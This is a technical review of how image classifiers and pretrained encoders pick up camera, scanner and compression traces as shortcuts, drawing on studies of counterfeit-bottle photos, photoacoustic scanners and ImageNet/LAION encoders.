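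Forensic researchers have also trained networks specifically to remove what a picture shows. *Noiseprint* (Cozzolino and Verdoliva, 2018) retrained a neural denoiser, which outputs the noise in a picture, on patches of 48 × 48 pixels. Training pushed the outputs for two patches closer together if the patches came from the same camera model and the same position in the frame, and pushed them apart otherwise. Since matching patches usually showed different things, the network could make their outputs agree only by discarding the content and keeping the traces of processing. Each batch contained 50 groups of four matching patches, and training used every pair among the 200.

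The rule about position is needed because a patch that starts at the corner of a JPEG block has a different pattern from one that starts three pixels to the right, and averaging the two would blur both. The trained network turns a whole photograph into an image-sized residual, the noiseprint, in which a region pasted from another camera is often visible to the naked eye. The network needs no reference pictures and works on camera models that were not in its training data.

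Later versions also took editing history into account when defining a match. *TruFor* (2022) applied 512 combinations of resizing, compression and other edits to its training images, and treated patches as matching only if they also shared the same editing history. Its residual, Noiseprint++, therefore reflects the whole processing chain as well as the camera. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) trains an encoder to place photographs from one camera close together and to push each photograph away from an edited copy of itself. The copy shows the same scene but lacks the authentic camera traces, so the encoder cannot use subject matter to separate the two. For auditing a dataset, this kind of training is more useful than high accuracy in identifying cameras, because a tool that relies on subject matter would report a difference in origin wherever two classes look different.

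### Why shared traces are the likelier shortcut

A network learning to recognise blighted leaves can use these traces more easily than a device fingerprint. An early convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 × 3 or 7 × 7 pixels, over the picture and applies the same weights everywhere. A 3 × 3 filter with a weight of 1 in the centre and −1/4 on each of the four nearest neighbours computes exactly the difference that exposes simple demosaicing. Later layers only have to summarise how large the differences are. Using PRNU would require a separate weight for every sensor cell, which a sliding filter does not have.

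The traces also survive cropping because they repeat. A crop of 224 × 224 pixels can hold 784 JPEG blocks, and if it starts in the middle of a block, the grid shifts but keeps its spacing. Hadwiger and Riess trained EfficientNet on randomly placed patches that they also flipped and rotated at random. These are the usual ways to make a classifier ignore irrelevant detail, yet it still reached 96.3%. The traces don't depend on texture either. When the 2025 transformer network received the flattest patches instead of the most textured ones, it remained between 96% and 99% accurate on all four collections.

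Camera traces can survive recompression in altered form. Hadwiger and Riess passed their test photographs through five social networks and messaging apps. For an EfficientNet trained only on original files, accuracy per image in identifying the camera fell from 99.1% to between 4.6% and 9.8%. After training on the Facebook versions, the network identified the camera for 71.4% of Facebook images, and the same approach gave 90.4% for WhatsApp and 97.7% for Twitter. The higher figures are the relevant ones for shortcut learning, because a network that picks up a shortcut trains on the processed pictures themselves, whereas a forensic analyst often doesn't know what happened to a picture.

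Heavy shrinking is a more serious obstacle. If the loading software reduces a photograph to a quarter of its width, the JPEG grid shrinks from eight pixels to two, and at a tenth of the width it is finer than a pixel. Demosaicing patterns disappear sooner. Coarser effects of the processing, such as colour rendering and the level of noise, can persist. But if a curator shrinks the pictures before saving them as JPEGs, a new grid reaches the network intact.

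Shrinking damages PRNU even more. *Beyond PRNU* (2022) reduced photographs to 224 × 224 pixels, the input size of many networks, and PCE fell far below 50, the paper's threshold for a match. But the paper also reports a different device-specific trace, in the low and middle frequencies, that survives the reduction and separates phones of the same model. If other groups confirm this, a network could use the individual device as a shortcut even in small copies. Li and Law found individual devices particularly hard to identify when phones enhance pictures with AI as they take them.

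## Experiments in which a model reads the device instead of the subject

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) reported an early case of a network exploiting an acquisition trace in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, though their experiment was not about identifying cameras. They wanted a network to learn about objects without labels, so they cut two neighbouring patches of 96 × 96 pixels from an ImageNet photograph and trained the network to predict which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. A network can solve this task by recognising a cat's ear and a cat's mouth, but also by following a line from one patch into the next. To discourage line-following, they left a gap of 48 pixels between the patches and shifted each one at random by up to seven pixels.

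These precautions were not enough. Some of the patches that the network treated as similar had nothing in common except their place in the frame, and the researchers traced this to chromatic aberration. In some cameras the lens shrinks the green channel slightly towards the centre of the picture, so the coloured fringes in a patch reveal where it lay. The network can then get the answer from the positions of the two patches, without recognising what they show.

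To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict the coordinates of single patches. On the 10% of pictures where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green–magenta component of every pixel (turning a greenish (100, 130, 100), for example, into a grey (110, 110, 110)). The error rose to 0.321, so the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Ordinary clues to position, such as sky at the top, may explain the remaining advantage.

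Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, later changed the trace directly. Their network correctly identified which cell of a 4 × 4 grid a patch came from about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. When they exaggerated the inward shift of the green channel in 3,500 test photographs, the network located patches considerably better. Only that shift had changed, so the network must have been using it.

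The fringes helped because they look much the same at a given position in pictures from many cameras. Neither network recognised devices, which would require a trace that differs between cameras.

### Bottles photographed with five phones

*Machine Learning Advances for Practical Problems in Computer Vision* (Jackson, 2020) describes such a shortcut in an industrial project to detect counterfeit shampoo bottles from the batch codes printed underneath. Different printers produce slightly different dots, but human experts classify the codes correctly only about 60% of the time. The genuine and counterfeit codes had been photographed with different cameras, and the network learned to recognise the cameras.

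Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, reproduced the problem under controlled conditions. They collected 3,090 pictures of bottle undersides from two manufacturers, taken with an iPhone, a Huawei, a Samsung, a Redmi and a Vivo. Four people took the pictures in the same room under controlled lighting, and each photographed equal numbers of bottles from each manufacturer with each phone. A random tenth of the pictures served as the test set. The experimenters trained five networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, on three selections from the rest:

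- Balanced: both manufacturers, photographed with all five phones.
- Partial: both manufacturers, photographed only with the iPhone and the Samsung.
- Disjoint: Manufacturer 1 photographed only with the iPhone and the Samsung, and Manufacturer 2 only with the Huawei and the Redmi.

The test set was the same each time, with phone and manufacturer unrelated. These are the accuracies in identifying the manufacturer, averaged over four runs:

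| Training set | ResNet34 | ResNet101 | InceptionV3 | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.979 |
| Partial | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.893 | 0.945 |
| Disjoint | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.573 | 0.556 |

Between Balanced and Disjoint, accuracy fell by 36 to 47 percentage points. (The paper's text gives a drop of around 30%, which does not match its table.) A shortage of training pictures can't explain the drop, because Partial and Disjoint each contain four of the ten combinations of phone and manufacturer and so are about the same size. Disjoint has four phones and Partial has two, but the added variety didn't help because each phone in Disjoint appeared with only one manufacturer.

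The predictions for each phone show that the network had learned something, despite its accuracy of 0.505. After training on Disjoint, ResNet34 assigned every test picture from the iPhone and the Samsung to Manufacturer 1, and nearly every picture from the Huawei and the Redmi to Manufacturer 2. For the Vivo, which was not in the training data, it predicted a fairly even mix and was right 54% of the time.

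ResNet34 could have used the printed codes as a cue, since it reached 95.7% with them after training on Partial. But the phones were easier to learn, as the same network reached 99.9% when trained to identify the phone, and it learned this faster than it learned to identify the manufacturer. A network can therefore rely on a trace even when it could learn the real cue well, if the trace predicts the label perfectly and is easier to learn.

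### Which trace the networks used

Jackson and colleagues then tried to find out how a network recognises a phone. They removed or isolated possible traces and trained networks to identify which of the five phones had taken a picture. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.2.

| Network | Original pictures | Random colours | Black-and-white masks | 32 × 32 crops | Trained on left halves, tested on right |
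|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.229 | 0.665 | 0.992 |
| ResNet101 | 0.913 | 0.995 | 0.186 | 0.681 | 0.889 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.270 | 0.948 | 0.999 |
| AlexNet | 0.945 | 0.768 | 0.214 | 0.770 | 0.818 |
| VGG16 | 0.974 | 0.883 | 0.384 | 0.872 | 0.851 |

**Colour.** Under constant lighting, a model can easily exploit differences in how phones render colour, so the experimenters randomised hue, saturation, contrast and brightness during training. The ResNets and InceptionV3, which received 1,024 × 1,024-pixel pictures, still identified the phone almost perfectly. The accuracy of AlexNet and VGG16, which require 224 × 224-pixel pictures, dropped by 18 and 9 points respectively. Colour evidently helps when shrinking has removed some of the fine detail, but is not needed when that detail is available.

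**Lens distortion.** Comparing each pixel with the average of its surroundings turns a picture into a black-and-white mask of the printed dots. The mask removes colour and texture but keeps the spacing of the dots, which a distorting lens would alter. Most networks did little better than guessing on these masks, so the paper largely rules out distortion. But VGG16 scored 0.384, nearly twice the guessing rate and too high to be luck on some 300 test pictures. The networks also largely failed to identify the manufacturer from the masks, so the masks may be hard to learn from.

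**Small crops.** A window of 32 × 32 pixels covers about a thousandth of the picture and is far too small to show lens distortion, yet the networks still identified the phone in 67% to 95% of cases. Average accuracy did not depend on the crop's position, and even blank areas of plastic were often enough. The result on blank areas also counts against chromatic aberration, which appears only along edges. Greyscale pictures, which have no coloured fringes, gave roughly the same accuracy as the pictures with random colours. The remaining explanation is a fine texture that covers the whole picture.

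Neural networks seem able to identify a phone without memorising its photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), the fixed noise pattern of its sensor. This pattern differs across the sensor, so memorising it in the left half of the frame would not help a network with the right half. Yet networks trained on left halves identified the phone from right halves with accuracies between 0.818 and 0.999. AlexNet and VGG16 also recognised phones in shrunken pictures, where PRNU should be undetectable.

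By elimination, the most likely source is processing inside the phone, such as filtering, sharpening and compression, which leaves the same texture across the whole picture. The paper describes this as inconclusive, because proof would require full knowledge of how each phone processes its pictures. In the PRNU test, the right halves also came from the same photographs as the left halves, so anything common to a whole photograph, such as its exposure, could have helped the model. The average strength of the noise could also have helped, because it may be similar in both halves and may differ between phones, even though the noise pattern differs between the halves.

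Most of these tests also examined networks trained to identify phones, which may not use the same trace as the manufacturer classifier that relied on the shortcut. For that classifier, the researchers calculated faint changes to a picture that would flip its prediction from one manufacturer to the other. The changes clustered around the batch code and the seam of the bottle for the network trained on Balanced, but formed pink and green bands in blank areas for the one trained on Disjoint. The bands are consistent with a trace that covers the whole picture, though such changes are hard to interpret.

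The study used one phone per brand, so its results can't separate the effect of the individual phone from that of the phone model. If in-camera processing is the cause, a second iPhone of the same model with the same software should trigger the same predictions as the first, but nobody tested this.

### Medical scanners of the same model

Researchers often assume that they can safely pool images from several machines of the same model. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on photoacoustic scanners in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. These scanners send laser pulses into the body, where tissue that absorbs the light gives off ultrasound. An arc of 256 sensors records the ultrasound, and software calculates an image from it. By using several wavelengths of light, researchers can also estimate how much oxygen the blood carries.

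The study compared four MSOT Acuity Echo scanners. Measurements in a water tank showed that three of them differed in laser energy, sensor noise and the signal from the membrane covering the probe. The patient images came from devices 1 and 2. Device 1 had four broken sensors and ring-shaped patterns from electrical interference, and every eighth sensor in device 2 responded slightly too early. All these defects were visible as rings or streaks in the images.

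Bender and colleagues tried to remove the differences by correcting the sensor signals before the final images:

1. They shifted the signals of the early sensors back into line with those of their neighbours.
2. They broke the signals down into separate components (by singular value decomposition) and removed the interference. They did this only for the 64 outermost sensors, because treating all of them had also weakened the signal from the tissue.
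3. They averaged eight successive frames at each wavelength.
4. They replaced each broken sensor's signal with an average of its working neighbours.
5. They moved the image so that the skin always appeared at the same depth. Before this step, it lay about 1.6 mm deeper in images from device 2.

To measure how strongly the images still depended on the device, they used the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or nHSIC. Let each row of a matrix X describe one image as a list of numbers, and let Z be a column containing the device labels. After subtracting the average from every column, the version used in the study is

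nHSIC(X, Z) = ‖ZᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖ZᵀZ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 0 if no column of X has a linear relationship with the device, and 1 if the images vary only with the device. The corrections lowered it from 0.440 to 0.189. For health status it hardly changed, from 0.045 to 0.043, which suggests that the corrections removed little information about the disease.

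Yet a network trained to identify the device from the corrected images had an AUROC of 1.0. The two results are compatible because nHSIC measures how much of the variation between images is associated with the device, and a small share can be enough to identify it. Suppose four images, two from each device, have device labels −1, −1, 1 and 1. If a single number describes each image and equals its label, nHSIC is 1. Adding a second number unrelated to the device, with values 3, −3, 3 and −3, lowers nHSIC to 0.11, but the first number still identifies the device every time. A model may therefore still be able to identify the device perfectly, and use it as a shortcut, after a correction that lowers nHSIC or makes two clusters of images overlap in a plot.

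Cropping did not remove the trace either. The network had an AUROC of 0.98 on patches of 3 × 3 mm, about 1% of the image, when it used six wavelengths of light, and 0.74 when it used one. The trace therefore extends well beyond the visible streaks, and much of it is probably in how brightness varies between wavelengths.

The network may have recognised the hardware version rather than the individual machine, because device 2 has newer shielding and a European safety certification that device 1 lacks. The patients also took part in three different clinical studies, and any difference in procedure that coincided with the device would have helped the network tell the devices apart.

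### From no correlation to a complete one

The patient data covered 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect the disease and varied how closely it was linked to the device. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (N₁,diseased · N₂,healthy − N₂,diseased · N₁,healthy) / √(N₁ · N₂ · N_diseased · N_healthy)

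Here N₁,diseased is the number of diseased people scanned with device 1, N₁ is the total number of people scanned with device 1, and so on. At φ = 0, device and disease are unrelated. At φ = 1, device 1 scanned all the diseased people and device 2 scanned all the healthy ones. At φ = −1, the devices are swapped.

Every training set contained 96 people, 48 from each device, and half of the 96 were diseased. Only the pairing of device with diagnosis changed between sets. For φ = −0.5, device 1 supplied 36 healthy and 12 diseased people and device 2 supplied 12 healthy and 36 diseased, so φ = (12 · 12 − 36 · 36) / 48² = −0.5. Someone who knew only the device could guess the diagnosis correctly 75% of the time. The experimenters trained five networks at each of nine values of φ and averaged their predictions.

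They tested all the networks on the same 64 people, 16 for each combination of device and health. To find out how a network would perform if device and disease were linked in the test data as well, they did not need new images. It is enough to measure its accuracy in each of the four groups and weight the groups differently. For example, the share of diseased people that the network detects (the true-positive rate, TPR) is

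TPR(φ) = (1 + φ)/2 · TPR₁ + (1 − φ)/2 · TPR₂

where TPR₁ and TPR₂ are the rates on each device. The same approach gives the AUROC. Bender, Knopp and colleagues, in the study's *Supplementary*, report the AUROC for every combination of training and test correlation, including these:

| | Test φ = −1 | Test φ = −0.5 | Test φ = 0 | Test φ = 0.5 | Test φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training φ = 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
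| Training φ = −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Training φ = −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Training φ = −1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The networks trained without a link between device and disease performed about equally well across the whole range. Those trained at φ = −0.5 did best when the test data had a complete link in the same direction as their training data, and worse as the link weakened and reversed. On test data at φ = −0.5, which a random split of their own training collection would also have, they scored 0.82, while the networks trained without a link scored 0.76. A developer who compared the two on such a split would choose the biased networks.

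At a training correlation of −1, the disease did not affect the predictions. Maps of the image regions that influenced these networks showed the arc-shaped pattern of electrical interference, which the corrections had evidently not removed.

### What each design can establish

A classifier may do worse at a new hospital because it relied on the old scanner, but also because the patients are older, the disease is milder or the images are noisier. Bender and colleagues ruled out such explanations by drawing all their training sets from the same pool of patients and changing only the correlation between device and disease. The bias grew as the correlation got stronger and changed direction when the correlation was reversed. Noisier images could pull an AUROC down towards 0.5, but they would not normally push it to 0, which requires a cue whose correlation with disease is reversed between training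 and testing.

Jackson and colleagues tested only no correlation and complete correlation, so their study can't show how strong a correlation must be to do damage. But they controlled lighting, background and photographer far more closely than a clinical study can. They also tested a phone that was missing from Disjoint, whereas Bender and colleagues had patient images from only two devices. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tied ImageNet classes to JPEG settings and likewise found that sensitivity to traces rises with the correlation.

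The weakest correlation that will bias a network remains uncertain. The photoacoustic study reports that bias was already evident at φ = ±0.25, and the estimates in the table change steadily. But each group in the test set has only 16 people, so one person shifts a group's accuracy by more than six percentage points. With a test correlation of 1, the 95% confidence interval is 0.39 to 0.79 for networks trained at −0.25 and 0.59 to 0.95 for those trained at 0, so these intervals overlap widely. Even the score of 0.34 for training at −0.5 has an interval of 0.16 to 0.54, which includes chance level.

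These intervals reflect only the choice of test patients, but the choice of training patients also matters. Training at −0.5 and at 0.5 should give mirror-image results, and therefore the same AUROC on balanced test data, but the scores were 0.68 and 0.75. The values at all nine test correlations come from the same 64 people, so they are not separate tests. If one of the four groups is unusual, the whole curve shifts.

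The small groups also limit the study's evidence for balanced training. For the networks trained at φ = 0, the gap between devices in the share of diseased people detected was 0.13, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.44. This is consistent with both equal performance and a large difference.

These figures come from a convolutional network, and the study reports the same pattern for SwinV2, a transformer. However, the supplement's AUROC and accuracy tables for the two networks are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. Until a correction appears, the tables do not count as confirmation from a second network.

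## Camera and compression traces in large pretrained image encoders

The networks in the bottle and scanner experiments each learned a single task from images collected for it. Many developers now take a large pretrained encoder, leave it unchanged, and train only a small classifier on its output. The potato institute could build its blight detector this way from a few hundred photographs. But if the encoder gives similar representations to pictures with the same compression, the classifier can easily use compression as a shortcut from the start of training.

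Ramos and colleagues tested 47 encoders as their developers had released them, covering three kinds of training:

- Vision-language training (24 encoders, including CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) teaches an encoder to match pictures from the web with their captions.
- Supervised training (11 encoders) teaches it to predict ImageNet labels.
- Self-supervised training (12 encoders from the DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3 families) uses no labels. The encoder learns to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture, such as crops with different colours.

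### What linear probes recover

To study processing traces, the researchers recompressed pictures from ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, at JPEG quality 75, 85 or 95, with or without chroma subsampling. They chose one of these six settings at random for each picture, so a probe could not infer the setting from the subject. In other versions, they varied the sharpening (three strengths), the size (halved, unchanged or doubled) and the interpolation formula for resizing (four types).

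On ImageNet, probes on the best vision-language encoders identified the JPEG setting more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing. They also exceeded 80% for sharpening and size, compared with 33% by guessing. The interpolation formula was the hardest to recover, but the best encoders scored well above the 25% expected by chance. Many supervised encoders also did well, mostly those using ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. Self-supervised encoders generally scored lowest.

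The camera probes needed photographs with intact headers, because nobody can assign a camera to a picture afterwards. The researchers built FlickrExif, a collection of 356,459 Flickr photographs from 2000 to 2024, with at most ten per photographer per month. The headers record the camera's make and model, exposure time, aperture, focal length and ISO (the sensor's sensitivity setting). To keep the probes from using the subject, the researchers masked the central 95% of each picture, which left a frame too thin for the encoders to recognise ImageNet classes.

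The probes still predicted camera attributes well above chance. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was above 20% with every vision-language encoder and above 30% with some. Some supervised encoders stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%, although self-supervised encoders did best on some other attributes. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that probes also use the subject of the photo when it is visible.

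These figures come from a corrected version of the study. After the original conference version, Ramos and colleagues wrote on their project page that self-supervised encoders seem to hold very little information about the camera. In the conference version, each encoder kept its own cropping settings, and the mask was apparently applied before the crop. A common routine shrinks the shorter side of a picture to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which cuts 16 pixels from each edge of a square picture. Ramos and colleagues had masked 90% of each picture, which leaves a frame at most 13 pixels wide on a 256-pixel square, so some encoders may have received a blank image. The corrected version gives all encoders the same crop and applies the mask afterwards, and the differences between training types are much smaller.

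Even the corrected manufacturer results may partly reflect the age of the pictures. The nine manufacturers include Kodak, which stopped making digital cameras in 2012, and Apple, whose first phone appeared in 2007. A probe could separate many of their pictures by era, for example by how much the loading software shrank them.

The researchers tested whether the camera also affects which pictures an encoder treats as similar. They found the ten nearest neighbours of each unmasked FlickrExif photograph and counted how many came from the same type of camera, smartphone or conventional. The share was 70% for a large CLIP encoder, 59% for a SigLIP encoder, 54% for a DINOv2 encoder and 53% for a supervised vision transformer, where 50% would mean no effect. People photograph different things with phones, which probably explains some of the excess. But subject matter should affect DINOv2's neighbours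 too, so the much higher figure for CLIP suggests that the camera itself contributes.

### Compression that matches the right or the wrong class

To measure the effect on classification, Ramos and colleagues labelled each test picture by a vote among its nearest neighbours, ten for ImageNet and one for iNaturalist. This classifier has no weights of its own to train, so it can't learn to ignore a trace that the encoder represents strongly.

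An example with invented numbers illustrates the design. Suppose a test picture shows an owl. On content alone, its similarity is 0.70 to the most similar owl in the training set and 0.65 to the most similar hawk. If a training picture has the same JPEG setting as the test picture, their similarity rises by 0.08.

| Training pictures with the test picture's JPEG setting | Similarity to owl | Similarity to hawk | Prediction |
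|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.78 | 0.73 | Owl |
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | Owl |
| Only the right class | 0.78 | 0.65 | Owl |
| Only the wrong classes | 0.70 | 0.73 | Hawk |

The second row is the usual robustness test. All similarities fall by the same amount, so the neighbours stay in the same order and the test does not reveal the problem. In the experiment, this arrangement usually scored only slightly below the first, as did a fifth in which every training picture had a random setting. For some encoders, accuracy rose substantially when only the right class had a matching setting and fell substantially when only the wrong classes did.

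JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation formula mostly made no difference. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised encoders (again mainly ConvNeXts), and self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive. Ramos and colleagues give an example from a vision-language ConvNeXt, one of the most affected encoders. When all pictures had the same compression, four of a picture's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its class. This rose to eight when only pictures of its class shared its compression, and fell to two when only pictures of other classes did.

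The last two arrangements are deliberately extreme. They require a new training set for every test picture, so that all the wrong classes share its compression. In a real collection, usually only some of the wrong classes would. The effect is also small in many networks. Stojnić and colleagues define a distraction score as the difference in accuracy between these two arrangements. For a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, the score was 2.7 percentage points for JPEG and 4.2 for resizing.

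### The same scene through two cameras

Recompressing a picture doesn't change which camera took it, so to test the effect of cameras in a similar way, Ramos and colleagues collected PairCams, a dataset of 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, both on automatic settings and without flash.

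Given a smartphone picture of an object, such as a teapot, the encoder should rank the older camera's picture of the same object above pictures of everything else. In one version of the test, the other pictures also come from the older cameras. In the second, they come from smartphones, so only the correct match comes from a different type of camera than the query.

All the encoders did worse in the second version. Vision-language encoders lost the most, and one that was nearly perfect in the first version could drop below 85% in the second. The scenes are the same in both versions, so differences in what people photograph can't explain the loss. However, modern phones render colour and contrast in visibly different ways from old compact cameras, and the test doesn't separate these visible differences from faint traces. Two devices also dominate the collection, an iPhone XR (295 pictures)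 and a Canon IXY 630 (285), so the result depends heavily on how those two differ.

Researchers do not yet know how far such effects distort the evaluation of finished systems. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that barely visible changes in JPEG quality affected how vision-language models ranked on tasks involving markers drawn on pictures. This is ordinary sensitivity to processing rather than a shortcut, but it means that saving the test images differently may reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

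### Links between compression and subject in ImageNet

Ramos and colleagues suspected that self-supervised encoders retain less information about these traces because their training alters the colour and sharpness of images so heavily, and the researchers' own training runs supported this. But this can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP encoders are trained without such alterations and also retain less information about JPEG compression than other vision-language encoders. The released encoders also differ in training data, size and design, so it is hard to attribute a difference to the type of training alone.

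Stojnić and colleagues proposed a cause in the training data. Pictures of some subjects tend to come from certain websites or cameras, so their traces help to predict the label or caption, and the encoder learns to use them. To measure how closely compression and subject go together, they used Cramér's V, which extends the phi coefficient from the photoacoustic study to variables with more than two categories:

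V = √[ χ² / (n · min(r − 1, c − 1)) ], with χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here n is the number of pictures, r the number of classes and c the number of JPEG settings. For each combination of class and setting, O is the number of pictures observed and E the number expected if class and setting were unrelated. V is 0 if there is no association and 1 if the association is complete. Suppose 60 of 100 owl pictures and 40 of 100 hawk pictures have JPEG quality 75, and the rest have quality 95. Every E is 50, so χ² = 4 · 10² / 50 = 8, and V = √(8/200) = 0.2.

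V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, the full collection with about 21,000. Both values are low, and part of each is due to chance, because the mix of compression settings would vary a little from class to class even if compression were unrelated to the subject. With about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, this variation alone gives a V of roughly √(999 / 1,280,000), or 0.028. For the 14.2 million pictures of ImageNet-21k, it gives about 0.039. If the published values don't already correct for this, the real associations are closer to 0.038 for ImageNet-1k and 0.054 for ImageNet-21k.

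The researchers then compared released networks of four designs (ConvNeXt, FlexiViT, Swin and ViT), each with one version trained on each collection. The versions trained on ImageNet-21k consistently retained more information about processing and cameras, and these traces affected their outputs more. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. ImageNet-21k also has eleven times as many pictures and many more classes, some of which differ only in fine detail, and a network that has to preserve fine detail will also preserve traces. The training procedures differed slightly as well. A comparison of only two collections cannot separate these explanations.

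### Tying compression to class

Stojnić and colleagues therefore created the correlation themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings (eleven quality levels from 75 to 95, with and without chroma subsampling) and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet-1k class. They recompressed every picture with its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, so V roughly equals p. They trained a ResNet50 on each of seven versions of the dataset, from p = 0 to p = 100%.

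About 45 classes share each setting, so even at p = 100%, a network that used only the compression trace would predict the right class about 2% of the time. The trace is useful because it narrows 1,000 candidates to about 45, but the network still needs the image content to choose among them.

At p = 0, a probe could hardly identify the JPEG setting from the network's representation. The probe's accuracy and the distraction score both rose as the correlation grew. Classification accuracy on the original test pictures hardly changed while the correlation was weak but fell markedly when it was strong. It rose instead on test pictures with the same link between class and compression as the training set. As in the photoacoustic study, a test set that repeats the training correlation makes the biased network look better.

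All seven training sets contain the same photographs with about the same overall mix of settings. They differ only in how settings are paired with classes, so the increase in sensitivity must come from the pairing. The experiment also gave similar results with two vision transformers, and with 13 image sizes instead of the JPEG settings.

The comparison with ordinary ImageNet is harder to interpret. A network trained on the original files retained more JPEG information than the one trained at p = 0, which the paper presents as confirmation that the natural correlation has an effect. But besides removing that correlation, random recompression adds a new trace on top of the old ones and shows the network every class at many quality levels, which may teach it to ignore compression. The natural correlation is also far weaker than most of the artificial ones. The runs show that correlation can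 make an encoder sensitive to compression, but they don't establish how much of the sensitivity of released encoders it explains.

In another variant, the researchers tied some classes completely to a setting and left the others random. This had a stronger effect than tying the same percentage of pictures in every class, and they concluded that fully tied classes matter more. But tying whole classes also creates a stronger overall correlation, which may explain the difference by itself. Tying 20% of the pictures in every class gives a V of 0.2, while tying 20% of the classes completely gives about √0.2, or 0.45.

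As the correlation between JPEG setting and class grew stronger, probes also got better at recovering resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, none of which was linked to the labels. For resizing, this may be partly because resizing a compressed picture changes the spacing of its block grid, and a network that has learned to measure the grid will detect the change. Aperture has no such direct connection. The paper's more general explanation is that the network learns to preserve many kinds of low-level detail. This also made the networks somewhat better at detecting generated images, although *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector based on DINOv3 that compression and resizing hardly affect.

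Probes at successive depths of the network show that the difference arises in the deeper blocks. After the second of a ResNet50's five blocks, probes could already identify the JPEG setting well, whether the network had trained on ordinary ImageNet or on pictures whose compression was strongly correlated with their class. Accuracy rose further after the third block in both networks. In the deeper blocks, it fell for the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept rising for the other. Early layers evidently pick up compression traces in either case, and the training data determine whether later layers discard them. Probe accuracy for resizing followed the same pattern, although resizing was not correlated with the labels.

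### Camera settings and captions

CLIP and similar encoders learn from captions, so ImageNet labels can't explain their sensitivity. Stojnić and colleagues therefore examined Re-LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web pictures, about 40 million of which still have camera data in their headers. They used software to sort the captions of these pictures into 6,238 topics, which served as classes. Some topics differed in camera settings. Football pictures, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of building plots, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time.

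The researchers drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each. They labelled every picture with its combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO, and measured the association between this combination and the topic:

| Subset | How they selected pictures | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | For each combination, only its 40 most frequent topics | 0.396 |
| Baseline | At random | 0.255 |
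| Weaker | For each combination, equal numbers from every topic | 0.166 |

These values can't be compared directly with those for ImageNet, because they concern camera settings instead of compression and use different categories.

The researchers trained a ResNet50 from scratch on each subset with CLIP's method. The network trained on the stronger subset had consistently higher distraction scores than the baseline, and the one trained on the weaker subset tended to have lower scores. The network trained on the weaker subset also recognized ImageNet classes best, and the one trained on the stronger subset did worst. Two other network designs gave similar results. The probes, however, showed no clear pattern.

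The two measures can disagree because a probe, like the device classifier in the photoacoustic study, can pick up a faint signal. If training shrinks a number that marks the camera type to a tenth of its size, a probe can compensate with a weight ten times as large. But the number then contributes only a hundredth as much to the squared distance between two pictures, so it has much less influence on which pictures count as neighbours. Even the weaker subset has a substantial correlation, so retaining some camera information could have helped all three networks during training. The distraction scores are better evidence here because they measure how much that information interferes with recognising the subject.

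The LAION runs are still weaker causal evidence than the ImageNet ones. The researchers could not change which camera took an existing photograph, so they changed the correlation by choosing different photographs. Topics common in one subset were generally common in the others, but the pictures within a topic may differ. Aperture and focal length also have visible effects, such as how blurred the background is, so a network that responds to them is not necessarily using an invisible trace.

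Self-supervised encoders also retain some traces, although they are trained without labels or captions, so correlation with labels or captions is not the only possible cause. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that traces help these encoders match two altered copies of the same photograph, because both copies went through the same camera and compression.

### Traces learned from generated images

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by training on generated pictures, which no camera took and which can all be saved with the same settings. Stojnić and colleagues tested this with pictures of the ImageNet classes from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Every picture had the same high-quality JPEG compression. The resulting network was about as sensitive to traces as a ResNet50 trained on the original photographs:

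| Training pictures | Probe accuracy, JPEG | Probe accuracy, resizing | Distraction, JPEG | Distraction, resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 37.3% | 63.4% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Generated pictures | 29.9% | 61.6% | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% | – | – |

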